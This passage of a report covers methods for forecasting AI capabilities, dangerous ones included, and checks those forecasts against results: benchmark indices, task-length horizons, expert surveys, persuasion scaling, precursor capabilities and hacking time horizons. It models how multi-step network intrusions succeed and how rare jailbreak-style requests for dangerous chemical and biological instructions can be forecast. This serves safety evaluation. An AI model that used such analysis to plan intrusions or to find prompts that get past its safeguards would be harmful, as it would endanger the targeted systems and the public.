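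The remaining variation in scores can matter a great deal to someone worried about one ability. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the general index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On an index made from software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A forecast of the general index would not have shown which model was better at programming. Epoch also has an index for hacking.

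The index also doesn't measure anything its benchmarks leave out. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Task length as a measure of ability

METR's time horizon has units that people can understand without a conversion chart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first pays skilled professionals to do its tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time:

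p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. If β is 1 and h is 12 hours, the model should succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore three hours, which is a more useful figure than the 50% horizon for somebody who needs reliable work.

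The time horizon measures a task's difficulty for people, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a competent newcomer to the project, who needs longer than someone who already knows the code.

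To forecast, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon over time, which amounts to assuming a constant doubling time d:

h(later) = h(now) × 2^(months / d)

In its report on a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) uses its original data to estimate that time horizons doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth then seemed to speed up. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, a little more than double that of GPT-5, released three and a half months earlier. This implies a doubling time of about three months, though two models are thin evidence for a trend. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of 18 hours by the end of 2026, while a three-month doubling time gives about 100.

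Newer measurements are much less precise, so it is hard to tell which is right. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean the horizon had barely grown since Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, and the high end would mean it had doubled almost four times. Opus 4.6 could do most of METR's tasks, leaving few long ones that it might fail. METR had timed human attempts at only five of the 31 tasks in the larger set that take people eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

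In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The problem remained in November, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a seven-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals more than eight months of progress. The trend is therefore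 better evidence about how fast models are improving than about what they can do now. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time itself.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian estimated from the data how the difficulty of tasks for AI depends on the time they take humans, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Tasks hardly got more difficult for AI between two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the historical trend may reflect models crossing this easier range. Outside it, the relationship was close to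 a straight line, so the problem is smaller for extrapolations that start from several hours.

METR's trend also comes from self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. Agents did worse in METR's studies when tasks were messier or when people judged the whole result, as they would in most jobs. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and AISI has measured a separate horizon for hacking.

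### From a release date to an agent's score

Pimpale and colleagues made one of the few published forecasts that start from a date and predict scores on tasks close to the dangerous ones. They published it in February 2025 with predictions for January 2026, so it can now be checked.

The intermediate measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The ratings work as in chess: a 100-point lead means users should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. Elo predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than PC-1, but nearly every leading public model had a rating, and ratings have no maximum.

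The calculation has two steps. Pimpale and colleagues first picked out the models that had a higher rating than everything released before them, and fitted a straight line from release date to Elo:

Elo = c × date + d

They then fitted an S-shaped curve from Elo to benchmark score using all the models they had, assuming that leading and weaker models follow the same curve. To forecast a score, they put a future date into the line to get an Elo, then put that Elo into the curve.

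Before using the method, the researchers tested it on 38 older models and six question-answering benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted the method to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. The typical error (root mean square) was 9.5 percentage points. Using PC-1 as the intermediate step instead lowered it to 8.2, and predicting scores directly from the date raised it to 12.5. These errors are reasonably small, but some of the test periods lasted only two months, while the forecast for agents had to reach almost a year ahead.

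Pimpale and colleagues then forecast performance on three benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, Cybench has 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research. On RE-Bench, the code the agent is given scores 0 and a strong expert solution scores 1, but an agent can score higher than 1.

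Because elicitation affected scores so much, the researchers made two forecasts where they could. For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with a simple scaffold that allowed 50 messages and two million tokens. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best scores from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their scaffold and 62% with the best public one, a larger gap than many of those between model generations. The results in the last column come from Epoch AI's later review of forecasts for 2025.

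| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecasts should be compared with the best published results. The forecast was six points too high for SWE-bench Verified, well within the errors from the earlier tests, but 16 points too low for Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that their high and low forecasts for Cybench were close together, and suspected that few people had yet tried hard to get good scores on it. If so, the past results understated what models could do, which made the forecast based on them too low. This is a concern when forecasting dangerous abilities, because fewer people publish their best efforts at hacking than at fixing software.

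The comparison that makes RE-Bench look like the largest miss is unfair to the forecast, because the forecast assumed METR's light elicitation and the final result covered only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had also predicted that agents would reach a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents reached it by the end of 2025, within the interval, but a range of almost eight years is little help to a developer deciding what to build next year.

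The forecast did not account for models that reason at length before answering, which OpenAI had introduced with o1 in 2024. Pimpale and colleagues expected this omission to make their numbers too low. It may have had that effect for Cybench, but the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

### Asking 421 people

Forecasters can also use information that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a rumour about a new method or a guess about what companies will publish. The usual way to combine their answers is to take the median, so that a few wild guesses have little effect.

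AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, ran such a survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. They forecast both benchmark scores and the danger levels that OpenAI would assign to its models as of the end of 2025. Because the same people made both kinds of forecast, the survey is the most direct comparison available between forecasts of general performance and forecasts of dangerous capability.

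Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. In Epoch's review, 73% reported some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%.

The danger levels came from OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. The weapons category covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The ratings described models before OpenAI added safeguards.

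| Question | Start of survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI risk level: hacking reaches medium | low | 60% chance | yes |
| OpenAI risk level: weapons reaches high | medium | 30% chance | yes |
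| OpenAI risk level: autonomy reaches medium | low | 65% chance | yes |
| OpenAI risk level: persuasion reaches high | medium | 40% chance | void |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

#### How good were the benchmark forecasts?

The forecasts were good, with the clear exception of Cybench, where the best score rose by 47 points and the median forecaster expected a rise of only 27. Epoch's review found two likely reasons in some respondents' explanations. Some thought the challenges were simply very hard and didn't extrapolate from past scores. Others expected companies to withhold high scores because they might draw attention to how dangerous their models were. Respondents had also started from an outdated number. The survey gave the best score as 35%, but the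 US government's AI testers had already measured 45% with o1.

Pimpale and colleagues' formula predicted scores slightly more accurately than the median respondent on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. On each benchmark, the two forecasts were close and wrong in the same direction. In this small sample, human judgement added little to extrapolation, at least for scores with a published history.

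The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. People who answered before the announcement had given a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 passed before the end of 2024. People who answered afterwards were somewhat too optimistic. Pooling the two groups produced 40%, almost exactly the final result, although neither group had been that accurate.

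Some of the other results are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after aren't strictly comparable. The Cybench figure covers 39 of the 40 challenges.

Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The intervals contained the answer 87% of the time for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average across these five benchmarks was 81%, very close to the intended 80%, but only 58% of the revenue intervals contained the answer. These percentages come from many people predicting a few events, so they don't amount to hundreds of independent tests. Still, respondents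 apparently judged their uncertainty about benchmarks fairly well and were overconfident about revenue.

Epoch also compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group predicted benchmark scores slightly more accurately, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). When people expect human-level AI doesn't seem to affect how well they predict next year's scores.

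#### How good were the risk forecasts?

All three of the questions that Epoch counted as resolved came out "yes", which gives these Brier scores:

- hacking: (1 − 0.60)² = 0.160
- weapons: (1 − 0.30)² = 0.490
- autonomy: (1 − 0.65)² = 0.123

The average is about 0.26, marginally worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

Three questions are too few to show much about the forecasters' skill, even though the result looks bad. Events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, so a 30% forecast isn't refuted when the event happens. Even if all three probabilities had been exactly right, the expected Brier score would have been about 0.23, because uncertain events always produce some error. The actual score of 0.26 is only slightly worse.

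The result also depends heavily on how the weapons question was resolved. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025 and changed how it tracked biological and chemical risks. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question to resolve as "ambiguous" for that reason. Epoch's later review lists it as "yes" because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original definition of high risk. If the question had been voided, the average over the remaining two would have been 0.14, and the survey would have looked like a success. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, so nobody can score that forecast.

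The respondents' mistake on the weapons question is still informative. Under the 2023 framework, a model reached the high level if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave anyone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents argued that inventing a truly new threat would be hard for a model, and Epoch thinks they were right. But they gave too little weight to the second route, which only required helping beginners. They misjudged uplift, which none of the benchmark trends in the survey measured.

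Unlike a test score, a risk level is a company's own decision about its product, and the company can choose the higher level as a precaution when its tests are inconclusive. Predicting that OpenAI will rate a model as high risk therefore involves predicting OpenAI's caution, commercial interests and choice of tests, as well as the model itself. The three "yes" answers show that OpenAI raised its ratings, but they are weaker evidence about how dangerous the models had become.

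The survey suggests that people who follow AI closely can predict next year's benchmark scores fairly well, but their record on dangerous capabilities is too short to judge. One reason to expect it to be worse is that benchmarks come with a series of past scores to extrapolate, while a risk level changes once or twice and then may disappear. The revenue forecasts suggest that AI's wider impacts may also be hard to predict. Many respondents used growth ranges that topped out at tripling, which would have given only $19 billion even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, faster than this unusually bullish group had thought likely.

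### Forecasts for 2026

The organisers repeated the survey for 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it was due to close on January 25 and would cover uplift as well as benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. The questions concern the whole of 2026, so final scores can't be calculated until the year ends.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published separate forecasts on January 14. In one, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours. Cotra had started from the long-run trend, which pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and added a little in case growth had sped up. By March 5, after the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low. The forecast may be hard to score properly,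 since 24 hours is beyond the range that METR could measure reliably in May.

The same set of forecasts put the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 169 by the end of the year. The best score in January was 154, and adding a year's growth at the recent rate gives 169.5. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With two months left in the year, the top score was roughly in line with the straight-line projection.

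Even this forecast needs a more careful rule than "the top score in December", because a model's score can change after its release as Epoch AI recalculates the index with new results. In Lee's earlier comparison, Fable 5.1 scored 164, two points below its October score. That difference is more than a month of progress at the January rate. A forecaster should specify which version of the index will settle the question, or predict the difference in score between a future model and a named existing one on the same version.

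## Predicting performance on dangerous tasks

A developer that can forecast its next model's general ability still has to work out how well the model will perform on a particular dangerous task. General ability is closely linked to hazardous knowledge, but much less closely to abilities that depend on post-training or on completing many steps in a row. Researchers have proposed several ways to forecast dangerous abilities more directly, but published tests of these methods mostly involve harmless tasks or existing models.

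### Hazardous knowledge follows general ability

The simplest approach is to assume that dangerous abilities rise with general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this assumption on 26 chat models. They used principal component analysis, the technique behind PC-1, to combine each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score. They compared that score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking.

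WMDP's correlation with the combined score was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for hacking. Training compute correlated about as strongly with WMDP, at 0.91, 0.83 and 0.86. (The paper reports these correlations as negative because it gives safer models higher scores.) Ordinary benchmarks in the same study correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, though this comparison slightly favors WMDP because a combined score is less noisy than a single benchmark. Even so, developers should expect a generally better model to know more about weapons unless they deliberately remove that knowledge.

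These are rank correlations, so they show that more capable models usually score higher on knowledge tests, but not how much higher. The sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024. A correlation can be high over such a wide range and still do little to help tell which of two leading models would score higher. Ren and colleagues did not try to predict later models from earlier ones, so their results don't show how far ahead the method works.

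A knowledge test also leaves out most of what makes a model dangerous. A model can answer questions about a pathogen without being able to guide a beginner through growing it, and WMDP doesn't measure whether a model can use tools, correct a failed procedure or offer help beyond what a search engine provides. General ability is also a weak predictor of how well safeguards will hold. Ren and colleagues found correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 between capability and resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), which means more capable models tended to be slightly easier to break.

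Developers mainly use general benchmarks to identify models that probably don't need more expensive tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says a developer can usually skip those tests if a new model scores consistently below one that was safe enough to release. This is a sensible use of a rank correlation, but it can't clear a model that the developer expects to be its best yet. For such models, the Forum accepts that nobody can yet reliably predict how gains on particular benchmarks will translate into real-world capabilities.

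### Persuasion and training compute

Persuasion is a good test case because researchers can measure its effect directly on thousands of people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each person of an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

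Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points of persuasion, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.13. The models spanned more than four orders of magnitude in compute, so the trend amounts to over six points from the smallest model to the largest. When the researchers gave open models identical post-training, the gain was 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, the gain was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there was no reliable trend.

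Post-training can make a model more persuasive without an increase in scale. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o as equal in scale, yet the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain from scale.

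Suppose a forecaster had started from the August version's measured effect of 8.6 points and used the overall trend to predict three other models from outside estimates of their compute:

| Model | Compute relative to GPT-4o | Forecast effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 10.3 | 9.1 |

The forecast puts the three models in exactly the reverse of their measured order, even though these models helped to determine the trend.

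Changes that required few resources also had large effects. In one experiment, a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, which had used an estimated 50 times as much training compute. Across models, telling the model to argue with facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

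The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes model size as playing "only a modest role". That is fair when predicting the next leading model, but not when comparing it with a tiny one. A developer planning a run with ten times the compute should forecast a gain of about 1.6 points from scale, with a range of several points either way for post-training and prompting, which is wider than the gain itself. Differences between developers also persist in newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

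These results don't translate directly into votes. Participants were paid, their conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such discussions outside a survey.

### Operations with many steps

A break-in takes far more steps than a conversation, and an attempt can fail at any of them. If steps are independent, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% almost quadruples the chance of completing AISI's 32-step network attack, from 19% to 72%. The expected number of errors in a full run falls from 1.6 to 0.32, and the chance of an error-free run is roughly *e* to the power of minus that number. On a test of single steps, the same rise looks like a benchmark reaching its ceiling.

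Forecasting a full run from single steps requires very precise measurements. A model that completes half its runs has a success rate of 97.9% per step. If a forecaster gets that rate wrong by one percentage point, the forecast for the full run will be wrong by 14 to 19 points. To get within ten points, the forecaster would need results from roughly 2,000 attempts at single steps, assuming all steps are equally hard.

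An obvious objection is that models can notice their mistakes and try again, so one error needn't end the operation. Suppose a model succeeds at a step with probability *s*. After each failure, it gets another try with probability *r*, and its chance of success is the same as before. Its chance of eventually getting past the step is

q = s / (1 − r(1 − s))

and its chance of completing 32 steps is q³².

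| Success per try (*s*) | No recovery | Recovers from half of errors | Recovers from 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 18% | 49% |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 72% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | 94% |

The objection is correct, and multiplying single-step success rates can badly underestimate what a model can do. But recovery from errors also makes it harder to forecast from short tests. Of two models that both score 95% on single steps, one could complete 19% of full operations and the other 72%, only because the second recovers better. A developer has to run long tasks to find out which kind of model it has.

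Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 99.5% of the time on each of 31 steps and only 20% of the time on the remaining one. Its average success rate per step is 97%, which would suggest that it completes 38% of full runs, but it actually completes 17%. If a new model succeeds on the hard step 80% of the time, the average rises by less than two percentage points, while the share of full runs completed rises to 68%.

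Attackers can also repeat the whole operation. With a 19% chance of success per run, ten independent runs have an 88% chance of at least one success, provided the failures don't alert the defenders.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested three models on simulated networks, in scenarios designed to last four to 24 hours. Only Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain a multi-step intrusion at every level of difficulty. It was also the best model at the time on Cybench's short hacking challenges, so in this small sample, the ranking on short tasks predicted which model would do best on long ones. But the ranking alone wouldn't have shown that the other two models would fail to sustain an intrusion at every level.

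### Lesser abilities as early warnings

Some developers break difficult tasks into component skills, or give partial credit, to measure progress before any model completes the whole task. Many safety frameworks rely on a version of this idea. Experts start from a threat model and identify precursor capabilities, lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. The developer tests its current model for them. If it finds none, it assumes it can safely scale up by some amount before testing again.

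*Precursory Capabilities* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, defines precursors strictly, as skills without which the dangerous action would be impossible. It proposes arranging them from basic skills up to the "red lines" that no model should cross.

A precursor gives warning in time only if the gap between it and the dangerous ability is larger than the gap between tests. Suppose a developer tests models trained with 1, 4 and 16 units of compute. The precursor appears at 5 units and the dangerous ability at 15, so the test at 4 finds neither and the test at 16 finds both. If the dangerous ability appeared at 60 units instead, the test at 16 would find only the precursor, which would be a useful warning. For a forecast made before training, the gap between tests is the jump from one model to the next, including any improvements in algorithms. The developer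 knows roughly how large that jump will be, but not how far the dangerous ability is beyond the precursor.

Testing more often won't fix every problem. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a precursor ability and the dangerous ability it is supposed to predict can appear together if they have a common cause, and that better elicitation can suddenly reveal both in a model that had seemed safe. A model may also learn a missing skill from instructions or examples in its prompt. And the supposed precursor may be unnecessary. For example, a developer might wait for a model to invent new exploits and overlook a model that can break into systems using known flaws.

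In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart listed the assumptions behind these warnings. The developer has to assume that its tests measure the precursors, that it has elicited them well, that it is tracking everything that could raise capabilities, and that its forecasts from the results are accurate. They want developers to state and defend each assumption. A regulator could then see which assumptions a forecast depends on, though this wouldn't make a weak forecast stronger.

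Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how late a warning can come. They put dangers on a single scale of severity and take the most severe danger that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. If the model's true level is *y* and the threshold is *y\**, the chance that tests reveal the crossing is

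P = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from *y\** to *y*,

where r(u) measures how well the tests cover danger level *u*.

As an invented example, suppose *r* is 0.5 at every level and models gain one unit of danger every six months. The chance that tests have detected the crossing reaches 50% about eight months after it happens, and 90% after 28 months. With four times the coverage, those delays shrink to two and seven months. If no test covers the levels just above the threshold, the chance stays at zero until models have passed the uncovered range.

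Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests for severe dangers and tests near the estimated frontier. Their model is theoretical, and nobody knows the true value of *r* for a real set of tests. It also assumes that dangers come in a fixed order, which Barnett and Thiergart doubt.

Apollo Research wants developers to tell government AI safety institutes about a precursor to a dangerous ability as soon as they find it, before deployment. The institutes would warn one another and restrict access to the most sensitive information. Developers could also write precursors into their safety frameworks as finer thresholds for adding safeguards. Sharing would help when one company's tests are too far apart, because several companies' models cover more points on the path to the ability. It wouldn't help when the precursor and the ability appear at the same time.

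### Fine-tuning small models

If current models fail a task completely, a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) produced a trend by fine-tuning models on the task. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more training examples made it appear in even weaker ones. They used this pattern to estimate how capable a model would have to be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

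The method needs saved copies of a small model from different points in its pre-training, and training examples for the task. The researchers fine-tuned each copy on different amounts of data and fitted

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

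E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

To forecast an ordinary model, they set D to the handful of examples that a user would put in a prompt.

Snell and colleagues tested this on four standard benchmarks. They fitted the curves to a model with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they could predict the point at which the ability appears using models trained with up to 4.3 times less compute than that point requires. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2.3 and 1.9 on the other two benchmarks. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's coding score from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute, but it used problems that the small models could already solve occasionally. Snell and colleagues worked on the harder case of abilities that the small models had not yet shown. A factor of four is real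 progress there, though a new generation of models may use far more than four times the compute of the last.

Their standard for a successful prediction was also fairly loose, allowing an error of up to 0.1 in the loss, though many predictions were much closer. Separately, they predicted that Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, would start to solve a difficult set of coding problems at about 325 billion. The loss differed by only about 0.15 between those two sizes. Nobody could check this forecast because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large.

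Training examples for dangerous tasks are also hard to collect. Snell and colleagues often needed at least a few hundred examples, and a developer can easily collect that many mathematics problems but not that many records of complete network attacks. The fine-tuned model would also need tight security. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills. The method therefore looks more promising for single steps of an operation than for the whole operation. It also estimates only where an ability begins, so the developer still has to predict how quickly the ability will improve from there.

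### Predicting uplift

All of these methods predict what a model can do on its own. To predict how much it would help a person, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression from benchmark scores to uplift:

U ≈ β₁·BM₁ + β₂·BM₂ + … + βₙ·BMₙ

BM₁ to BMₙ are benchmark scores, and each β is the change in uplift associated with a one-point change in the corresponding score. A forecaster would estimate the β weights from earlier models that have both benchmark results and human trials. For hacking, the benchmarks might cover programming and writing exploits, and for biology, following instructions and graduate-level knowledge. The developer could then save expensive human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit.

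Vaccaro and colleagues haven't fitted this regression, and their review shows why it would be difficult. They found nine public evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks, which together report nine uplift ratios, with no more than four for any type of task. The only hacking study in the table reports no ratio. With so few results, a regression with several benchmarks could fit the existing data perfectly and still fail to predict new results.

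The ratios are also noisy. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported an uplift of 2.1 on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. Its system card for the next generation reported an uplift of 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same kind of task, and that result was not statistically significant. Since results for the same model can differ this much between two trials, a forecaster would need many more trials to learn how uplift changes between models.

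The equation also relates benchmark scores, which stop at 100%, to uplift, which can keep rising. If people can't do the task at all without AI, the uplift ratio is infinite and can't go into the regression. Before training, the forecaster would also have to predict the benchmark scores, and any error in those predictions would carry over into the predicted uplift. The proposal is better suited to its original purpose of estimating the uplift of a minor update whose benchmark scores the developer already has.

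Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps. The forecaster gives experts a dangerous-capability test, its scoring rule and any past results, then asks for the probability that a model will pass by a certain date. Unlike a regression, this is possible even when there are no past trials. The 2025 survey of 421 people partly tests how well this method works a year ahead. Respondents did worst on Cybench and on OpenAI's weapons rating, where many overlooked the help that models could give beginners. It would therefore make sense to ask for a probability for each route to harm before asking for an overall one.

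### Rare behaviour in a finished model

Even with a finished model, a developer can't test every request that users will make. If a safeguard fails once in a million requests, a test of a thousand requests will almost certainly miss the failure, but it will happen thousands of times a day in a service that handles billions of requests daily.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the requests that come closest to failure. They estimate the probability that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it is tiny, and look at how the highest probability rises with the number of requests. If *p* is the highest probability to expect among *n* requests, the relationship is approximately

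−ln p = c·n^(−k)

They fit *c* and *k* to the ten test requests with the highest probabilities.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million requests will do so about once in 18 attempts. The developer might never have seen a dangerous answer during testing, but should still expect some user to find a request that works fairly often.

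The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across a wider range of tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This accuracy can help a developer decide whether a safeguard is strong enough, though a tenfold error could still lead them to confuse a rare failure with a routine one.

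The forecasts depend on future requests resembling the ones in the test. Attackers can study the model's refusals and change their approach, and users may find new uses for the model, so a forecast based on old requests can be far too low. The method also requires a trained model, so it can help a developer decide whether to release the model or how closely to monitor it, but not whether to train it.

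## Checking forecasts against outcomes: hacking

Hacking is a good test of trend forecasts because several groups have measured it in similar ways since 2025, and because two models released in April 2026 did much better than the trends implied. Forecasters who extrapolated those trends were right that models would improve but badly underestimated how quickly.

### How AISI measures task length

AISI calculates a time horizon for hacking much as METR does for software. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's results on all the tasks to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

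Each model gets at most 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks and thinks recent models would benefit from even more. But without the lower cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap also makes old and new models comparable, but it means the trend describes what models can do with relatively few tokens.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. To find the rate of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from the appearance of reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

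Other researchers found similar rates. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reports a doubling time of about five months, measured in June 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, that put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019.

The horizons themselves are harder to compare. Peters estimated a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025, while Lyptus estimated about three hours for those of February 2026. If both estimates belonged to one series, the horizon would have doubled every seven weeks, much faster than either study found. Differences in method probably explain most of the gap, since Peters gave models only one attempt at each task. A forecaster can therefore use another group's doubling time more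 safely than its horizon estimate.

### The jump in April 2026

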